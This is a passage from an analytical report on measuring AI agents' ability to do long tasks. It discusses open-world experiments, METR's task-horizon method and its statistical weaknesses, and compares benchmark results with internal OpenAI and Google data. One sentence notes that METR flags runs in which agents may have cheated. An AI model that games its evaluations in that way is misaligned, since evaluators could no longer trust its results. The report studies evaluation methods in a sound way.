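According to Kapoor and colleagues, the compiler passed 99% of GCC's "torture tests", which are designed to expose faults. It also compiled the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. But the programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. When the code reached around 100,000 lines, the agents began to break working features when they fixed bugs, much as agents did in SWE-Milestone. The first fault listed on the project's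 public page was that the compiler couldn't compile "hello world", traditionally the first program a beginner writes.

Enthusiasts saw the compiler as months of expert engineering done in days, while critics thought it unimpressive next to what a competent compiler engineer would have produced. Kapoor and colleagues trace these different standards to uncertainty about what the experiment was measuring. The compiler is strong evidence that agents could work productively for two weeks on a well-specified job, but much weaker evidence that they could produce software good enough for everyday use. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers state before a run which claims a success would support.

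### The objection that single cases can't be compared

Critics can reasonably object that an experiment with one run isn't science. Another team can't reproduce it exactly, partly because online information changes, so an agent might find an answer next year that didn't exist this year. Comparing two models this way is also unreliable, because two runs of the same model can differ more than the two models do. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone.

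Kapoor and colleagues accept most of this. They reply that standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks unlike real work, so a method that avoids the problem has to give up some standardisation. They use these evaluations to find out what an agent can do at its best, and they don't recommend them for ranking agents. For instance, if one agent can publish an app with almost no help, app stores should prepare for many more submissions, whether the agent would succeed nine times in ten or only twice. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it.

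They also distinguish repeating a run from checking its analysis. Other researchers can't recreate Apple's ten-day review, but they can read the published logs to see whether the agent did what the report describes. This check is incomplete, since the logs of a long project can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and both people and programs may miss something in them.

The reply works well for early warnings but not for claims of generality, which concern what a system can normally do. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so researchers who publish their best run may make an unreliable agent look capable. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting how success depends on the number of attempts or the money spent. They also acknowledge that the write-ups often come only from the people who ran the experiment, with little independent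 checking. Unsuccessful projects may be less likely to be written up, though some of the best-known cases, such as the Pokémon game, are largely failures.

Testers can keep some of the realism and still repeat the test. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, an evaluation of hacking ability, uses real systems with real defences but starts every run with the same configuration and objective, and the agent has to find its own way in. Irregular points out that results from hunting for flaws in live systems depend partly on timing and luck, and that a disclosed flaw can't be reused as an uncontaminated test.

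This compromise suits projects whose surroundings a tester can copy. A tester could save a company's files and software as they stood on one day and give every agent the same copy, but couldn't copy Apple's reviewers or a shop's customers. The compromise also fixes the objective, so the agent can choose its method but not its goal.

### What can enter a battery's score

A task needs a rule for success, similar conditions for every system, and enough runs or related tasks to average out luck before it can count toward a battery's score. Simulated businesses can meet these requirements once testers set a pass mark based on what skilled people earn. They should then count as long projects with delayed feedback, not as tests of choosing goals, because the agent is always given its goal.

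Expert-rated tasks can also count toward the score. A battery could include 40 vague briefs like the library's. For each brief, a professional and an agent would each write a proposal, and reviewers would compare the two as in GDPval. If a professional spent two days on each brief at $100 an hour, the 40 human proposals would cost $64,000, and testers could reuse them for every new model. Three reviewers spending an hour on each brief would add $12,000 per model. The standard error at a 50% success rate would be about 8 points, which is imprecise but good enough to distinguish a system that usually matches professionals from one that rarely does.

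Open-ended projects don't have to be long, and these briefs are affordable because they are short. Forty month-long projects of the same kind would cost ten times as much for the human work alone. But a two-day proposal doesn't test what happens when the first idea fails. An analyst who suggests longer Saturday hours, for example, never has to deal with the result if nobody comes. A battery therefore also needs a few longer projects in which results arrive while the agent is still working.

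Open-world evaluations should be reported alongside the score. Suppose one agent publishes an app with five interventions and another builds a compiler for $20,000 under supervision. Counting each as a success and averaging them would give 100%, a number with no clear meaning. These evaluations are more useful for testing a claim of generality that a battery seems to support. If a system fails despite a generous budget and human help, that is a good reason to look for the kind of ordinary work that would refute the claim under Morris and colleagues' rule, although one failed run can't establish that the system never succeeds.

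Testers can then turn what they find into repeatable tasks. For example, the invented phone number could lead to a test of 50 ordinary forms, each asking for one detail the agent doesn't have. The agent would pass a form by asking for the missing detail, and its success rate could go into the battery even though the App Store experiment could not.

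## Task horizon: how the measure works and what it shows

Building, timing and running long projects costs so much that testers look for ways to predict results on them from shorter tasks. They can test a project's stages separately, but they have to repeat that work for every new project. Task horizon instead summarises how a model's success falls across a set of tasks as the tasks get longer, and testers can extrapolate that pattern to lengths they haven't tried.

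A model's task horizon is the length of task that testers predict it will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They measure length by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours should succeed about half the time on eight-hour tasks, more often on shorter ones and less often on longer ones.

### From timed people to a curve

METR starts with tasks of very different lengths. These five, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, show the range of its first suite.

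| Task | Human working time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for 30 times faster | 8 hours |

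The length of each task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, or an estimate if METR has no reliable timings.

METR first tries a new model on a small practice set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. METR scores each run as a pass or a failure, using a pass mark based on human performance if the task gives a graded score. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people check those runs before METR settles the scores.

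METR then fits a curve to the results, with the logarithm of human working time along the bottom and the success rate up the side. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as wide as the step from ten hours to twenty. The curve is logistic, which means that it has an S shape, close to 100% for very short tasks and close to zero for very long ones. Its formula can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

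where *p* is the predicted success rate, *t* is the task's human working time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half whatever the slope. METR's software searches for the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

METR gives less weight to tasks that belong to a family of similar tasks. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks has as much total influence as four unrelated ones.

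Psychologists use the same kind of curve to score exams, but they usually estimate each question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. METR instead bases difficulty on how long a task takes humans. This gives a result in hours, which people who have never seen the test can understand, but it treats two eight-hour tasks as equally hard even though a model may do one easily and be unable to do the other.

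### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Each time a task doubles in length, the natural logarithm of the odds of success falls by 0.6, so the odds shrink to about 55% of what they were. (In the formula above, *β* is then 0.6 / ln 2, or about 0.87.)

The model has even odds of completing an eight-hour task. A 40-hour task is 2.32 doublings longer, which gives odds of e<sup>−0.6 × 2.32</sup>, or about 0.25 to 1, and a success rate of 20%. A 160-hour task is 4.32 doublings longer than eight hours, and the model should complete it 7% of the time.

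| Human working time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 20% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 7% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are four to one. If the 50% horizon is eight hours and the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the 80% horizon is ln 4 / 0.6, or 2.31, doublings below eight hours, which is about 1.6 hours. For any success rate *p*, the horizon is *h*(1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the fall in log-odds per unit increase in the natural log of task length.

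A second model with the same eight-hour horizon but a slope of 0.4 would complete 15% of month-long tasks, twice as many as the first model, while its 80% horizon would be only 43 minutes. To predict success at other lengths, a battery's designers therefore need the slope as well as the 50% horizon, or a second horizon from which they can calculate the slope. For the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, and a slope of 0.6 gives a ratio within that range.

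METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which for the first model would be about two and a half minutes. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could completely change the result.

### What the number does not mean

According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review says that people often misread METR's original plot. A horizon is measured by how long a task takes a person, though an eight-hour horizon is easily mistaken for a model's ability to work on its own for eight hours. For the same reason, spending 19 days on one MirrorCode program did not give an agent a 19-day horizon.

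A model can complete some tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. A model's chance of success on a particular task at its horizon can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so someone delegating a particular job may face near-certain success or near-certain failure.

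A horizon describes performance on a particular set of tasks, which for METR is mostly well-specified software work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon on its suite doesn't mean that a model can do half of a lawyer's day-long jobs, or even half of what an experienced programmer does in a day on a familiar project.

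### From two seconds to twelve hours

In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. METR fitted a straight line to its logarithm against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

Part of the improvement came from agents getting better at recovering from mistakes, which long projects also require. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16, twice as many as GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks because it had passed more of the easy ones.

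METR has more confidence in the growth rate than in any single horizon. If its tasks are easy for models, every horizon is too high by a similar factor, and the growth rate hardly changes. Even if all the estimates were ten times too high, actual horizons would reach the estimated values in about two years at a seven-month doubling time.

The growth rate is less reliable if the errors in the human times differ between short and long tasks. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software projects, it got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on its own suite. One possible reason is that the human times for SWE-bench are for people who already know the code, and may understate a newcomer's time most on the easier repairs. That would make the weaker models' horizons look too short and the growth look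 too fast.

The table gives horizons for six models on the January 2026 suite of 228 tasks. Switching to this suite also made the recent trend steeper. The first five horizons are METR's January figures, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is the one Cotra gives.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
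| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March it found a mistake in its method, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly flatter than the data justified. For a strong model, most of the data lie where the curve is still well above 50%, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which raises the estimated horizon. Removing the penalty cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 11 hours and 59 minutes. It also lowered other recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for the strongest models in the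 table are probably a little high.

### When a suite runs out of hard tasks

Finding the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 failed few of the tasks in METR's suite. No task was longer than 30 hours, and Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. The suite was close to saturation, the point at which a model solves too many of the tasks for the suite to measure its ability well.

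METR calculates its intervals by repeating the analysis on many altered copies of the data. Each copy is drawn at random from the families of tasks, then from the tasks in them and then from the runs, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. If a copy leaves out most of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, it has little data on where the model's success drops, and the horizon can come out at 60 hours. The interval therefore stretches much further above the estimate than below it, as the last column of the table shows.

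The estimate can also depend heavily on which few long tasks are in the suite. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. For most models the difference was 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which test research engineering. Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so the high scores are probably genuine.

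Failures on very short tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and those failures flatten the fitted logistic curve. When METR changed the record of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed record is strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. These figures imply a success rate on 160-hour tasks of roughly 17% with the real record and 6% with the changed one. Failing a few easy tasks therefore makes the model look almost three times as likely to finish a month-long project, which can't be right.

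METR compared its curve with about ten alternatives, including one that assumes every model fails at least one in 200 tasks of any length, even very short ones. Reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on unseen families of tasks used a single slope for all models. With so few long tasks, a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. A shared slope is probably also better for predicting success on long projects, because a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the prediction the further a project is from the tested lengths.

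The human times are another source of error. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fell within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to include some whose length was overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models near the edge of the suite. METR's best guess is that removing this noise would lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no change to 60%. METR also drops failed human attempts, which lowers horizons, and nobody has shown which of the two errors is larger.

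METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on its chart. A 20-hour horizon on that suite would still be enough to place a model well ahead of GPT-5, but not to rank it against a model with a 30-hour horizon.

### The November 2026 update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that testing stronger models required longer ones. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November includes these longer tasks.

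The strongest public models now have horizons of about a week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the log-odds of success still fall by about 0.6 each time task length doubles, such a model would complete day-long tasks 80% of the time and month-long tasks 23% of the time. A year and a half earlier, o3 completed two-hour tasks about half the time.

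A week is a round figure, and the uncertainty around it is probably large. The longer tasks should help, because they give METR more failures to fit the curve. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. In the earlier suite, when nobody had completed a task, a METR researcher estimated its length, sometimes with an expert's advice. If the new estimates are about as accurate as the old ones, a task labelled "40 hours" could easily take a person 10 hours or 160. Errors in both directions partly cancel over many tasks, but if most of the estimates for the longest tasks are too high, the newest models' horizons would be too long and growth would look faster than it is.

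The reported week can be compared with two forecasts by Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours on METR's kind of software task. A week of work, or 40 hours, is at the upper end of her first range and well short of her second guess. The year isn't over, though, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow from 40 hours to 100 in almost five months.

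#### Whether progress has sped up

A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven months. Much of this difference comes from the period each figure covers, so it does not show that progress has doubled in speed since 2025. The seven-month figure covers the whole trend from 2019. For models since 2024, METR's first suite already gave 109 days, or 3.6 months, and its second gave an even shorter time.

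Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months. This doesn't match the 2025 paper, but it is close to the 131-day doubling time that METR calculated in January for models released since 2023. The November figure is therefore good evidence that this faster growth has continued, but weak evidence that it has accelerated again.

The 2025 paper extended its trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would reach about that length around the middle of 2027, about a year before the earliest date in that range. This forecast assumes that the trend holds, that the reported 40 hours is accurate, and that METR can still find tasks hard enough to measure a horizon that long.

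### Why designers of batteries want a horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are poor at tracking progress over several years. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that if the benchmarks that would challenge AI systems in 2027 haven't been built yet, nobody can forecast scores on them. The 2025 paper adds that some designers keep only the questions that the best existing models get wrong. This makes a benchmark last longer, but also makes the models look worse against people than they would on a fair sample.

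Reporting results in hours avoids much of this trouble. A designer can replace saturated short tasks with longer ones and keep the same unit, so GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra can appear on one chart even though no single task would distinguish both from their neighbours. Results from different sets of tasks still aren't fully comparable, since changing the tasks in January moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But average scores on different sets of tasks can't be compared at all.

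A horizon also depends less on the mix of task lengths in the battery than an average score does, and a designer can use the curve to calculate a score for any mix. Suppose someone spends 20% of their work hours on half-hour tasks, 30% on three-hour tasks and 50% on 24-hour tasks (three working days). For the model with an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives success rates of 92%, 70% and 28%, which average 53% when weighted by hours. A reader with different work can repeat the calculation with the same horizon and slope.

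Extrapolating from the curve is attractive mainly because it saves money. In the earlier example, human baselines for 84 month-long projects cost about $4 million, whereas predicting the same model's 7% success rate at 160 hours costs nothing once the curve exists. But if the suite's longest task takes 30 hours, the prediction is for projects more than five times as long as any the model has attempted.

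A designer could check the prediction by running the model once on each of ten month-long projects. If the true success rate were 7%, the model would succeed on three or more of them only about 3% of the time, so three successes would be good evidence that the curve's prediction was too low. Ten failures would do little to distinguish a 7% success rate from zero, because a model with a 7% rate would still fail all ten about half the time.

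## How far task horizon can stand in for long projects

A designer who skips the ten month-long projects and relies on the curve's 7% assumes that difficulty keeps rising evenly as tasks get longer, that the human times are right, that software resembles other work, and that tidy tasks timed on newcomers resemble messy jobs done by people who know the work. There is good evidence that difficulty rises fairly evenly over the lengths METR has tested, but poor evidence that tidy tasks resemble messy ones.

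### Whether difficulty rises evenly with length

METR's curve treats every doubling of human working time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using METR's records of 26 models on 228 tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between the log-odds of success and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans with a curve fitted to the data, which can bend but never reverse direction. All the models share this curve, so it shows how hard tasks of each length are for AI models in general.

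The curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In METR's suite, 20-minute tasks are barely harder for models than 3-minute ones. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, unlike degrees Celsius, which always stand for the same change in temperature.

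To test whether the bent curve was better, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Their two versions of the bent curve beat a METR-style straight line on all 12 scoring measures. But much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the bent curves and the straight line nearly coincide, so the flat stretch matters more for the history of the trend than for current horizons.

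*BRIDGE* (2026) reports that a straight line explains 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks. This result and the flat stretch seem to conflict, but they can both be right because the tasks range from a few seconds to 30 hours, or about 15 doublings, and the flat stretch covers only about four of them.

The larger problem for long projects is that the trend may not hold past 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line, and the curve could turn flat or steep again. Suppose a model has a horizon of 30 hours. If the log-odds of success keep falling by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, it should complete 19% of month-long projects (160 hours). If difficulty stops rising at 30 hours, it should complete 50%, and if difficulty rises twice as fast from there, only 5%. Results on shorter tasks can't show which is right. The longer tasks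 that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 make it possible to test this, but only up to the length of those tasks.

Forecasts have the same weakness. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### How well the human times are known

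In its calculation, METR treats each task's human working time as exact. But Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the times in the suite are expert estimates, because METR had no valid timings for those tasks.

ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis in November 2026 with the uncertainty included. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and their margins of error widened by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by about as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

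An error of 2.3 times in a model's task horizon can greatly change a claim about that model, but it hardly affects the trend. A reported horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92, which is about two working days or more than two working weeks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, though, the same error shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. Task horizon is therefore better for estimating roughly when models will reach some level than for stating what a model can do today.

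ErnestScribbler describes a bias that could change the doubling time but can't be tested without more data from METR. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones. METR would then underestimate the best models' horizons more than the weaker models', and real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

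### Whether software stands for other work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that time horizons in mid-2025 differed widely between kinds of work. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, though these were growing at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

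Those levels are out of date. GPT-5.5 completed most of the two-minute tasks in the cleaned-up version of OSWorld, so its horizon for that kind of work must be well above two minutes. The differences between domains probably remain, since METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude. A designer who knows only a model's software horizon can't predict its horizon for legal research or video editing.

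Similar growth in many domains would be some evidence that the trend is general. But a critic of METR's chart, replying to readers at Transformer, argues that the domains are not independent evidence, because many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in the same way, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks. This seems a fair objection to treating nine similar graphs as nine confirmations. Epoch AI found a related pattern when it looked for faster progress in recent years. The three measures that had sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much.

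For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human barely predicts whether a model will succeed, so a horizon means very little. Suppose one model completes 52% of one-hour tasks and 48% of ten-hour tasks, and a second completes 55% and 51%. Their 50% horizons would be about 3 hours and 18 hours. The second model would appear to handle tasks nearly six times as long, although it is only three percentage points better at either length.

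METR found little connection between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens and colleagues also found a weak connection across a broad range of job tasks, and AI success on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index did not decline with project length. A tester should therefore plot success against human time for each kind of work before calculating a horizon for it. If success hardly falls as human time increases, the average success rate is more informative.

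### Messy work and inside knowledge

METR's tasks are easier to specify and score than most jobs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR counted how many of 16 "messiness" factors each longer task had, such as whether a mistake is hard to undo or a limited resource can run out. With each additional factor, agents' success rate fell about 8 percentage points further below what task length alone would predict.

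The tasks had about three of the 16 factors on average, and none had more than eight. METR's researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. If the effect stayed the same outside the tested range, six extra factors would lower the success rate by about 48 percentage points, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into almost none. Nobody has shown that it does, and the effect may level off. But the calculation shows that a horizon measured on tidy tasks is weak evidence about a messy project of the same length.

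METR also found that agents improved at a similar rate on its messier and cleaner tasks. This supports using task horizon to track progress, at least over the modest range of messiness in the suite.

How long a task takes also depends on how well the person doing it already knows the project. Newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to make repairs to its software, so a 40-hour horizon measured in newcomers' time might correspond to about two to eight hours for an experienced employee.

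### What agents complete inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies now publish some data on how well agents do jobs that company staff give them. These jobs are real, so they test several of the assumptions at once.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports agents' success rates on tasks grouped by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. An AI classifier judges whether the agent completed each task, and the rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tasks were more often failures than successes, the published rates are too high.

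OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the figures to October. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working unaided completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that a person would need two to four hours to do, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

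The table compares these rates with those a METR-style curve would predict for a model with a 40-hour horizon, the working week reported for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. The predictions use the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and assume that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. The last two columns repeat the prediction assuming that OpenAI's estimates are in staff hours and that a newcomer would take 5 or 18 times as long.

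| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October | Predicted from a 40-hour horizon | Predicted if newcomers take 5 times as long | Predicted if newcomers take 18 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 91% | 71% | 45% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 84% | 57% | 31% |

The unadjusted horizon predicts about twice the success that OpenAI observed, but applying the factor of 18 makes the prediction match almost exactly. The match may be luck, because the factor comes from a few repairs to METR's own software and nobody has said whose hours OpenAI's estimates represent. Still, inside knowledge alone might explain anything from a modest part of the gap to all of it. Messier work and stricter standards could also contribute, since reviewers reject some code that passes tests.

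Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Both are software work at one company, but a task horizon averaged over them would not describe the agents' performance on either kind of task well.

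Requiring an agent to work unaided is a strict standard for work that people supervise anyway. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so the success rate with help was more than twice the rate without it. This also helps explain OpenAI's statement that it has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as able to do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that needs one correction in an eight-hour job may save most of the eight hours, but it would fail METR's test.

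Google's data support the same conclusion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved even as AI takes over some parts. Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure measures how often people take part rather than how often agents fail, so a change that needed one comment counts the same as one that a programmer mostly wrote.

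### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of tasks AI can do. He calculates that, at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to benchmarks needing tasks that a computer can score, which favors clear-cut work and leaves out the messiness of real jobs.

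Naam inferred the METR horizons in this comparison from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks, instead of taking them directly from METR. The ratios of 33 and 41 use the scores of the models being compared. A second comparison uses the most capable models as of 1 September and gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

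Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

The two published success rates allow a rough check of both claims. A METR-style curve through OpenAI's October rates gives these horizons, along with a curve through the March rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
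|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 16-minute estimate is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it requires extending the curve to tasks far shorter than the two-to-eight-hour ones used to fit it. The horizon seems to have grown slowly at 80% success but fairly fast at 50%, where it doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's recent trend. The data therefore support Naam's claim that agents are still unreliable on short jobs much more than the idea that progress on real work has nearly stalled.

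### Replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections to his argument: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some real tasks may be impossible. A further objection is that staff choose which tasks to delegate.

#### The benchmark horizons are reconstructed

An inferred horizon is weaker evidence than a measured one, especially above 16 hours, where METR considered its own earlier measurements unreliable. The 26.7-hour figure looks too high. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. The reported figure for the best public models in November was about one week.

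The ratio of 33 is better supported. If Naam used the same 12 minutes for OpenAI in both comparisons, the benchmark horizon behind that ratio is 6.6 hours. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, so METR's reported result gives a similar ratio without using the ECI.

However, the choice of 80% makes the gap look larger. At 50% success, 40 hours is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. METR (2026) also explains in a January note that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons, because its curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit both ends separately. A model that gets better at hard tasks can even get a lower 80% horizon. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten. A comparison at 50% is safer for METR's models, though it is weaker evidence of whether anyone could rely on them.

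#### Staff choose what to delegate

OpenAI's researchers choose which jobs to give agents, and they presumably keep for themselves the ones they expect agents to fail. If so, the success rate across all their work would be lower than 46%, and the gap would be wider than Naam found. They may also delegate more ambitious jobs as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over the year, so staff choosing tasks better could explain part of the rise. Suppose, using Udinmwen's figures, that agents do only two kinds of job and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and 25% of complex inference coding. If the share of checks rises from 30% to 70%, overall success rises from 41% to 63% without any improvement in the model. OpenAI could remove this effect by having each new model attempt a fixed sample of old tasks.

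#### Some tasks may be impossible

In real work, people sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, for example because the data is missing or the bug is in another company's software. But most of METR's tasks are known to be possible, because people have completed them.

Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 20% of tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them, and its 80% horizon becomes meaningless. If 19% were impossible, a model with METR's 40-hour horizon would see its 80% horizon fall from 8 hours to about 15 minutes. That alone would produce a gap about as large as Naam's, and it would keep the internal 80% horizon short however good models became.

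The objection can't explain the lower success rates on longer jobs, though. With 19% of tasks impossible, that model should complete about 74% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46%. Impossible tasks could explain the difference only if they made up about half of everything OpenAI's researchers delegated, which is hard to believe.

#### Anthropic may be far ahead

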